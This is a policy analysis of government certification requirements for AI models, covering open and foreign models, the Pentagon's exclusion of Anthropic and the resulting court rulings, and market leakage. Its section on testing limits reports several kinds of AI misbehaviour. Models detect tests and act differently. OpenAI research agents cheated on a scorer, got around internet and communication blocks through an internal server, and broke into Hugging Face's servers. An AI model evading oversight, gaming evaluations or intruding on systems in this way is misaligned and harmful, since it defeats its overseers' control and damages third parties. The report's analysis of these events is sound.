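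Open models trail the best closed models by so little that slow certification can cancel the closed models' lead. Suppose open models are four months behind, and a developer submits the best closed model for testing on the day of its release. If the test takes one month, the certified model is still about three months ahead of the best open one when agencies can buy it. But if the test takes six months, the certified model is about two months behind, and staff would have to accept a worse product to follow the rule.

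One way to reduce the problem is to certify open models as well. CAISI can test them without the developer's cooperation and has already done so. It concluded that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. A certificate for an open model would apply only to the original parameters, though, so an agency would need to check that nobody had altered its copy.

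### Models from foreign developers

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 come from Chinese companies. An official can use any of these models through the developer's app or a hosting company, or download it. The app is the easiest to get, but it sends whatever the official types to the developer.

In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek because they feared for the security of official data. An official who loses the app may switch to an approved chatbot, or may use DeepSeek on a private phone, which exposes the data just as much. Where the ban allows it, an agency could instead run the model on its own servers, which would solve the data problem but leave the model's safeguards just as weak. DeepSeek traffic from government networks could fall in all three cases, so a fall alone would not show whether a ban has made an agency safer.

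For buyers outside the United States, the leading closed models are foreign too, and the US government can cut off access to them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. If a ministry abroad had Fable 5 as its only certified model, it would have had to stop work or use something else, whereas a model it had already downloaded would have kept running. That risk gives foreign governments a reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve even if they prefer the certified one.

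### AI features inside ordinary software

Many office programs now include an AI tool that drafts emails, summarises meetings or answers questions about a document. Staff can use it without a new purchase, and it may arrive in a routine update. The tool often relies on a leading closed model, so it can be nearly identical to a certified system without having its own certificate.

A purchasing rule covers AI features built into larger products only if it applies to components. The federal contract clause, for example, exempts products in which the language model plays a minor part. This exemption seems reasonable for a spelling checker, but staff can come to rely on a feature long after the agency has signed the contract.

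An AI model can be built into another company's product, as Anthropic's Claude was in the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir operates Maven, which is the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence. Analysts used Maven to examine satellite images and drone footage. An inventory of the department's AI contracts that listed only Palantir would have omitted Claude.

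### Older versions

As with certified software, an agency may have to choose between an old certified version of a model and a better new version that is uncertified. It may also have an uncertified version that it bought before the rule took effect. Existing contracts can keep such systems in use for a long time, as the exemption in OMB's memo on biased AI shows.

AISI's comparisons suggest that a closed model four to seven months old has about the same cyber skills as the best open-weight model. For office work, few people may notice the difference between the older closed model and its latest version. An agency can use the closed model only until its developer retires it, whereas a developer can't retire an open model that people have already downloaded.

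The older version may even be safer, because a model from before the April 2026 jump in cyber skills cannot help an attacker as much as its successors can. But it may also lack later improvements to its safeguards and make more mistakes. A rule that pushed every agency to adopt the newest certified model could therefore reduce errors while putting more dangerous capabilities into use.

### Staff using personal accounts

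An employee can open a consumer chatbot on a phone within minutes. The chatbot may use the same model the agency has certified, in which case it will behave much the same way. The added risk comes mainly from the consumer account, because the agency cannot see or record what the employee enters, or control how long the company stores it.

Staff have a strong reason to use unapproved AI tools if the approved one is slow, refuses ordinary requests or does not exist. Officials gave GAO similar reasons for agencies' use of cloud services outside FedRAMP. A certification requirement may therefore cause little unapproved use if agencies can choose from several good certified systems, and a lot if they have only one poor one.

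To measure how a certification rule affects unapproved AI use, researchers need survey results from before and after the rule. If 30 of an agency's 100 employees used personal accounts for work before the rule and 40 did afterwards, the rule could account for at most 10 of those 40. A question about whether someone has ever used an unapproved tool also counts a single experiment the same as daily use. Security companies that sell software to detect such use have an interest in high figures.

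### The exclusion of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government excluded Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, from its purchases in a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its models. The exclusion gives some idea of how quickly a large buyer can change supplier, but it was not a test of safety certification.

The military had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic was the first advanced AI developer to supply agencies that do classified work. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to remove them, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Four days later he designated Anthropic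 a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Because of the designation, the Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products (a self-declaration, in the ISO terms used here), according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But contractors did not have to remove the products until a contracting officer told them to in writing.

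The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that reserved the right to refuse. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Since many of the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, he considered the terms a risk to the whole supply chain. The limits he described are much broader than the two uses Anthropic says it refused.

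Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and that the appeals court had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors. Seventeen former national security officials supported it in an October court filing, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warned that developers would hesitate to adopt safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. Certification requirements, by contrast, are supposed to encourage developers to adopt safeguards.

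### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, struck down one of the two designations. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. Lin ruled that the designation did not meet the law's terms and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the government did not have to show hostile intent. It pointed to one incident in which Claude had declined questions from an agency's researchers and another in which Anthropic had objected to a possible operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion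 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and the court considered that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required hostile intent.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government edition of Claude after delivery, but the court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since every developer trains its own models and most update them.

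In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### How quickly the Pentagon switched

The Pentagon signed contracts with three other suppliers, Google, OpenAI and xAI, during the dispute. On 31 August it announced that ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's model, were joining Google's Gemini on its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). People familiar with the Pentagon's AI told the BBC that OpenAI's tools were also being used more widely in some military departments.

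Removing Claude took longer. The Pentagon missed its August deadline, and staff were still using Claude for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran until shortly before the Pentagon announced it had stopped, according to BBC findings published in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, attributed the delay to how deeply Claude was built into Maven. The Pentagon stopped using Claude eight months after the designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. But on 20 November Michael said only that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain work, or for anything Anthropic refused to do.

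Pentagon staff also valued the Anthropic tools they were losing, and one of the BBC's sources said they used them, including the Mythos models, throughout the dispute. Mythos was particularly good at finding software flaws, and the former officials cited the Pentagon's continued interest in it as evidence that excluding Anthropic was harmful. A close substitute for Claude in everyday work might therefore not match Mythos in cyber defence.

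If a certification requirement excluded a model, new orders would probably move to certified rivals within weeks, but existing systems would probably take months to change. An agency could shorten the delay by requiring contractors to build products whose AI model can be replaced. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the Pentagon's switch made its AI safer or riskier, because much of the work is classified.

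### Anthropic's other customers

Anthropic told investors that the government's actions might cause it material losses, and it has claimed billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The figure is the company's own estimate, which no court has tested.

Anthropic's total revenue kept growing, though more slowly. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In the third quarter alone it was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent on the previous quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. These figures imply that revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. Thezvi attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, customers' dislike of some new models and possibly the time of year. The June export order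 also interrupted sales. Total revenue therefore cannot show how many private customers left because of the designation, or how many came because they admired Anthropic's stand.

The growth does show that a developer with enough private customers can survive losing the Pentagon, and Anthropic did not drop its restrictions to win the business back. It was in the same position as the firm in the earlier example that gave up government sales because certification cost more than those sales were worth. A developer that objected to a safety test could make the same choice and keep selling the untested model to everyone else. Most developers would probably be more willing to accept a test than Anthropic was to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons, especially if the test were cheap and several governments accepted the result.

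## Whether the lessons from timber apply to AI evaluations

A developer that refuses a safety test and sells its model to private customers is doing what some loggers do with uncertified timber. European timber rules had no clear effect on imports, so it is tempting to expect just as little from a similar rule for AI. That argument relies on five premises:

1. Covered buyers are a small part of demand.
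2. Suppliers can easily produce more of the uncertified product.
3. Suppliers pay for certification unit by unit, so they certify only what covered buyers want.
4. A certificate shows that a product is less dangerous.
5. Harm follows sales, so we can estimate it by counting the uncertified products people buy.

Someone who accepts all five would expect other buyers to take up what the government refuses, with little change in total harm.

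### How much AI the government buys

The US government's direct purchases are a small part of the AI market. A $200 million government award is 0.8 per cent of the $25 billion a year that OpenAI was rumoured to be earning in early 2026, according to the analyst firm TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic's head of public sector expected the company's exclusion by the Pentagon to cost it more than $150 million a year in current and future defence contracts. That is about half a per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026.

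These figures leave out most civilian agencies and any models built into other companies' products. Government demand was also growing fast, and Anthropic's annualized public-sector revenue quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. But the government's share of the market would still have to grow many times over to reach the one-fifth used in the 1,000-unit example.

A government requirement to buy certified AI systems would matter more if private buyers copied it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that large buyers, insurers, auditors and investors can all push AI companies towards safety. Walmart and Apple already set labour and environmental standards for their suppliers. Insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, and some owners responded by installing new roofs. An insurer could similarly charge a business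 more for using an uncertified AI system.

A certificate could also help investors, who often struggle to judge AI companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their ability to assess the risks as good.

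Whether a business would pay for a certificate depends on who bears the danger. Moreira Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment with this formula:

Risk-adjusted value = E − λσ

Suppose a business values a system at E − λσ, where E is the expected return, σ measures how much the return could vary, and λ is how strongly the business dislikes uncertainty. If λ is 0.5, an uncertified system with an expected return of 100 and a σ of 60 is worth 100 − 30 = 70. A certified system that cost 10 more but halved σ would be worth 90 − 15 = 75, so the business would buy it even if no rule required certification.

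However, the formula includes only the business's own gains and losses. If the certificate shows that the system is harder for criminals to misuse against other people, σ stays at 60 and the certified system is worth only 90 − 30 = 60. Private buyers are therefore more likely to ask for a certificate that covers leaked customer data than one that covers biological weapons.

Insurers have a similar limitation, because they care about dangers that lead to claims. Moreira Tomei and colleagues also point out that many industries rely on the same few models, so one fault could cause losses across all of them at once, which makes the risk hard to price. Some AI providers promise to cover customers' losses without limit, which gives customers less reason to ask for a certificate. Cloud companies could have a wider effect, since each hosts models for many customers, but they also earn money from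 hosting uncertified models.

A government that didn't want to wait for private buyers could extend the rule to its contractors through a flow-down clause. The Anthropic dispute gives some idea of how much the clause's wording would matter. Defense Secretary Hegseth first announced that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). A source in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* said such a bar on corporate customers would be "a death blow" to the company.

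The formal designation was narrower. According to TechYes' *Anthropic responds to the Pentagon*, chief executive Dario Amodei said it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Anthropic's executives still warned that the company could lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon.

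A flow-down clause that covered everything a contractor uses would give developers a strong reason to certify. But it would also make testing errors more harmful, because a developer that wrongly failed could go out of business. Small contractors would have to replace uncertified tools they use only for private work, and some would stop bidding for government contracts.

### Whether uncertified supply expands easily

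Easy expansion is actually a reason to expect less displacement, because a purchasing rule leaks less when supply is elastic, as with software. When new producers entered the 1,000-unit market, private buyers took up 40 of the 140 units the government rejected, with a supply elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 10, which may be closer to AI, the market settles where:

700 × (1 + 10p) = 560 × (1 − 0.5p)

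7,280p = −140

p ≈ −0.019

The price falls by about 2 per cent instead of 14, and private buyers take only about 5 more units. Uncertified sales fall from 700 to about 565, and leakage is about 4 per cent.

AI supply seems to expand quickly. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI signed the deal Anthropic had refused, according to Axios. OpenAI did not have to build a new model first, although ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's internal AI portal only at the end of August.

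But the formula assumes many competing sellers, none of which can set the price. AI has a few large developers that spend heavily on training and then charge more than it costs to answer each request. Consider a developer that charges every user the same price and can serve another user at no cost:

| Monthly price | Government users | Private users | Revenue with the government | Revenue without it |
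|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 140 | 560 | **$7,000** | $5,600 |
| $8 | 140 | 710 | $6,800 | **$5,680** |

The developer earns more at $10 than at $8 while the government is a customer, but more at $8 once the government leaves. The lower price attracts 150 private users, more than the 140 government users the developer lost, so leakage is 107 per cent. This happens only if private users respond strongly to the price. If hardly any of them did, the developer would keep charging $10 and there would be no leakage.

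Fixed costs could also reduce leakage. A developer that couldn't pay for its next model without government money might cancel the model, so nobody else could buy it either. Government sales are around 1 per cent of a large developer's revenue, so a large developer is unlikely to be in that position, but a small one might be.

Computing capacity matters most in the short run. If a developer's data centres are full, it can sell waiting customers any capacity the government gives up. Supply elasticity is then close to zero, private buyers take all 140 units, and leakage is 100 per cent. A shortage would also bring back reshuffling, since each new government user of a certified model could push out a private one. Both problems should ease as companies build more data centres.

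Certified supply may remain scarce even then, because each new model has to wait for an assessor. Fast assessment would let certified supply keep up with uncertified supply, but it requires more staff and equipment, and a rushed assessor will probably miss more problems.

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose using competition to make regulation quicker and cheaper. Under their plan, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one but may switch to another. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the government can revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve the results. A company could not avoid this regulation by giving up government business, as a supplier can avoid a purchasing rule.

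Clark and Hadfield, both affiliated with OpenAI at the time, acknowledge that a private regulator might help its clients cheat in order to keep them, the same conflict of interest the Gujarat auditors had. They also warn that if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, there may not be enough business to keep several regulators competing. This is a serious problem for tests of the most advanced models, which few companies make.

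### One evaluation for many customers

AI seems better suited to spillover than timber because an assessor can test a model once, however many people later use it, whereas a timber auditor must visit each forest.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how one developer's safety work affects its customers. The developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. It first decides how much safety-training data to collect, then agrees a fee with each firm. Each firm can add its own safety training. The developer's data makes accidents less likely for every firm, while a firm's own data helps only that firm.

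For each firm, the total amount of useful data is:

k + n^ρ

Here k is the firm's own data and n is the developer's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data is less suited to the firm's task than the firm's own data. Each firm aims for the total at which one more piece of data would cost as much as it saves in accident costs. If the developer provides less than that, the firm makes up the difference.

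For example, let ρ be 0.5 and each firm's target be 30:

| Developer's data | Value to each firm | Firm's own data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 400 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A certificate that required the developer to collect 400 pieces of data instead of 100 would make nobody safer, because customers would do less themselves. If it required 1,600, every customer would be safer than it would have chosen to be. A certificate for the model therefore reduces accidents only if it requires more than customers would have achieved on their own.

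There is still a case for such a requirement, because the developer may invest too little in safety without one. It pays for all its safety work but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never reduces total safety work, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which has one firm and different assumptions about costs, weak regulation could make AI less safe. The predicted effect therefore depends on modelling choices that nobody has tested against real AI markets.

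The rules in Tsoy's model apply to every sale and nobody evades them, so they resemble a market-access law more than a purchasing rule. The model also treats all firms as identical and leaves out catastrophic risks. In an extension, a firm can instead use an open-weight model and do all the safety training itself. In the example above, that firm would stop at 30, even if the certified developer's customers had 40. Each switch would reduce the benefit of a strict standard.

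A developer can also limit spillover by selling a separate government version, as cloud companies did under FedRAMP. Testing may be a one-off cost, but the cost of some safeguards grows with use. A filter that checks every answer uses computing power each time, and it may block answers that private customers are willing to pay for.

A better certificate could make this problem worse. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that assessors should examine the whole system in use, including who uses it and who oversees it, because the same model can do well in tests and still cause harm in a particular workplace. That is a good reason to test a hospital's chatbot separately from a police force's, even if both use the same model. But certification costs would then rise with the number of uses, as they do in timber, and private buyers would benefit less from the government's certificate.

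The government could rule out separate versions by buying only from developers that certify every version they sell. In the earlier example, the firm sold 20 units to the government and 80 to private buyers, and the result depended on how much the standard added to the cost of each unit:

| Extra cost per unit | If separate versions are allowed | If the firm must certify every version |
|---|---|---|
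| Below 0.75 | Upgrades everything | Upgrades everything |
| 0.75 to 1.50 | Certifies a government version | Upgrades everything |
| 1.50 to 4.50 | Certifies a government version | Gives up government sales |

The stricter rule helps only in the case shown in the middle row. At a higher cost, the government has no supplier and private buyers are no safer. A developer that sells little to the government would give up those sales at an even lower extra cost, so the rule works best when the covered market is large.

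### What a passed test shows

Forests usually change slowly, but an AI developer can update a model, loosen its filters or connect it to new tools at any time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues similarly argue that tests before release examine a system at a single moment, and people may later use it in ways the assessor did not expect.

Tests are better at proving that a model has a dangerous capability than at ruling one out. If a model fails to break into a computer during a test, the assessor may not have found the right instructions.

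Some models can also detect that they are being tested and act differently, so a good result may not show how they will behave in ordinary use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that METR, an independent AI evaluator, no longer considers testing before release sufficient on its own. Clark and Hadfield cite the precedent of carmakers whose vehicles detected emissions tests and adjusted their performance to pass. The carmakers designed their software to cheat, but a model might behave differently in tests without its developer intending it.

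A model may also try to beat the scoring system. During the July 2026 tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, some of OpenAI's agents found the published paper and code for the test they were taking. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, although OpenAI's scorer didn't check this. The incident shows that a model can get the right answer without the skill a test is supposed to measure, but it doesn't show that the agents were hiding dangerous abilities.

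The best case for certification comes from aviation. American airlines had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024 on more than ten million flights a year, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation based on how the US aviation authority certifies aircraft. Other safety rules also contributed to this record. Clark and Hadfield use the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice abroad in 2018 and 2019, as an example of the limits of relying on private companies for oversight. Aircraft assessors can learn from decades of accident reports, but *Certified Safe* lists designing reliable experiments as one of the main unsolved problems for AI.

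A certificate will therefore probably be most useful for common problems such as wrong answers or leaked data. Assessors can test for these thousands of times and compare the results with what happens in use, which they cannot do for a disaster that has never happened.

The government could keep certificates up to date by making them expire whenever the developer materially changes the model. But if the developer releases a new version every 60 days and a new test takes 30, the latest version will be uncertified half the time. If the test takes seven days, it will be uncertified about 12 per cent of the time. Developers might also delay safety fixes to avoid retesting, unless the government let them install urgent fixes before the retest, as FedRAMP now does.

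### When harm does not follow sales

Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in proportion to the amount of text a model processes. That assumption is reasonable for everyday mistakes, since a chatbot that answers twice as many questions will probably give about twice as many wrong answers. It is much less reasonable for disasters, because a single misused or escaped system could do more harm than all the others combined.

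Suppose ordinary AI use causes 1,000 units of harm a year, and there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that one system causes a disaster with 1 million units of harm. The expected harm from the disaster is 10,000 units a year. A purchasing rule that halved ordinary harm would reduce total expected harm from 11,000 units to 10,500, or by less than 5 per cent. Lowering the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would reduce expected harm by twice as much, but the rule could do that only if it affected the system that might cause the disaster.

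The Hugging Face intrusion came mainly from a system that no customer could buy. In May and June 2026, OpenAI had begun training several research models that it did not intend to release. It had blocked many of the agents running on these models from using the internet or communicating with one another. They got around both restrictions through an internal server that stored software packages, where they left messages for one another.

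After the server failed in July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cybersecurity tests. It used weaker safeguards than in its public products to learn what the models could do. Agents running one of the research models found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

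On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed online. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity.

OpenAI has an interest in how people understand the incident, but two independent research firms also published reports on the same day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

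A rule that governments buy only certified AI would not have covered the research model, because it wasn't for sale. A certificate could instead cover the developer, including how it isolates models during tests, much as Cyber Essentials covers a supplier's own computer systems. But a developer that didn't want government business could ignore it.

A certification requirement could increase this danger if it led to more tests with reduced safeguards. Assessors would need secure facilities, which would add to the cost and might limit the number of assessors. But the intrusion is only one case, so it does not show that dangerous systems are usually ones nobody has bought. Criminals can misuse commercial products as well as models they download.

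Even a market-access law would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion if it applied only when a model went on sale. *Certified Safe* proposes a system of approval regulation that would begin earlier:

1. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power needs permission before it starts training.
2. During training, the regulator monitors the work and decides what the model must satisfy before release.
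3. After training, the developer carries out agreed experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets conditions for its use and for continued safety and security.

This could have given a regulator power over OpenAI's research model, if the model was large enough to need permission. But *Certified Safe* identifies unapproved use inside a company as one of the main difficulties, because the regulator may not know about it. A limit based on computing power may also be a poor way to tell dangerous models from safe ones. The regulator would need enough technical staff to inspect training and would have to protect the companies' secrets. Approval could also slow useful work, and one country's law would not stop developers abroad from training dangerous models.

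The five premises apply differently to timber, government software and AI:

| Premise | Timber | Government software | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered buyers are a small part of demand | True of direct purchases; about 2 per cent for Belgium's federal agencies | Varies by product, but demand was large enough for companies to build government editions | True of direct purchases, though a flow-down clause could reach many more buyers |
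| Uncertified supply expands easily | Partly; loggers can cut more, but new trees take years to grow | Yes; another copy costs almost nothing | Yes when computing capacity is available; no when data centres are full |
| Suppliers pay for certification unit by unit | Mostly; each forest needs an audit, and so do firms that handle the wood | No, but slow approval of changes encouraged separate editions | No if assessors test the model once; yes if they test each use |
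| The certificate shows less danger | Modest evidence in some places, depending on the scheme | Only for the version tested; no good evidence of fewer breaches | More likely for common errors than for rare disasters |
| Harm follows sales | Roughly, though some forests matter more than others | Partly; one flaw can expose many customers | Roughly for everyday errors; not for a system that escapes during testing |
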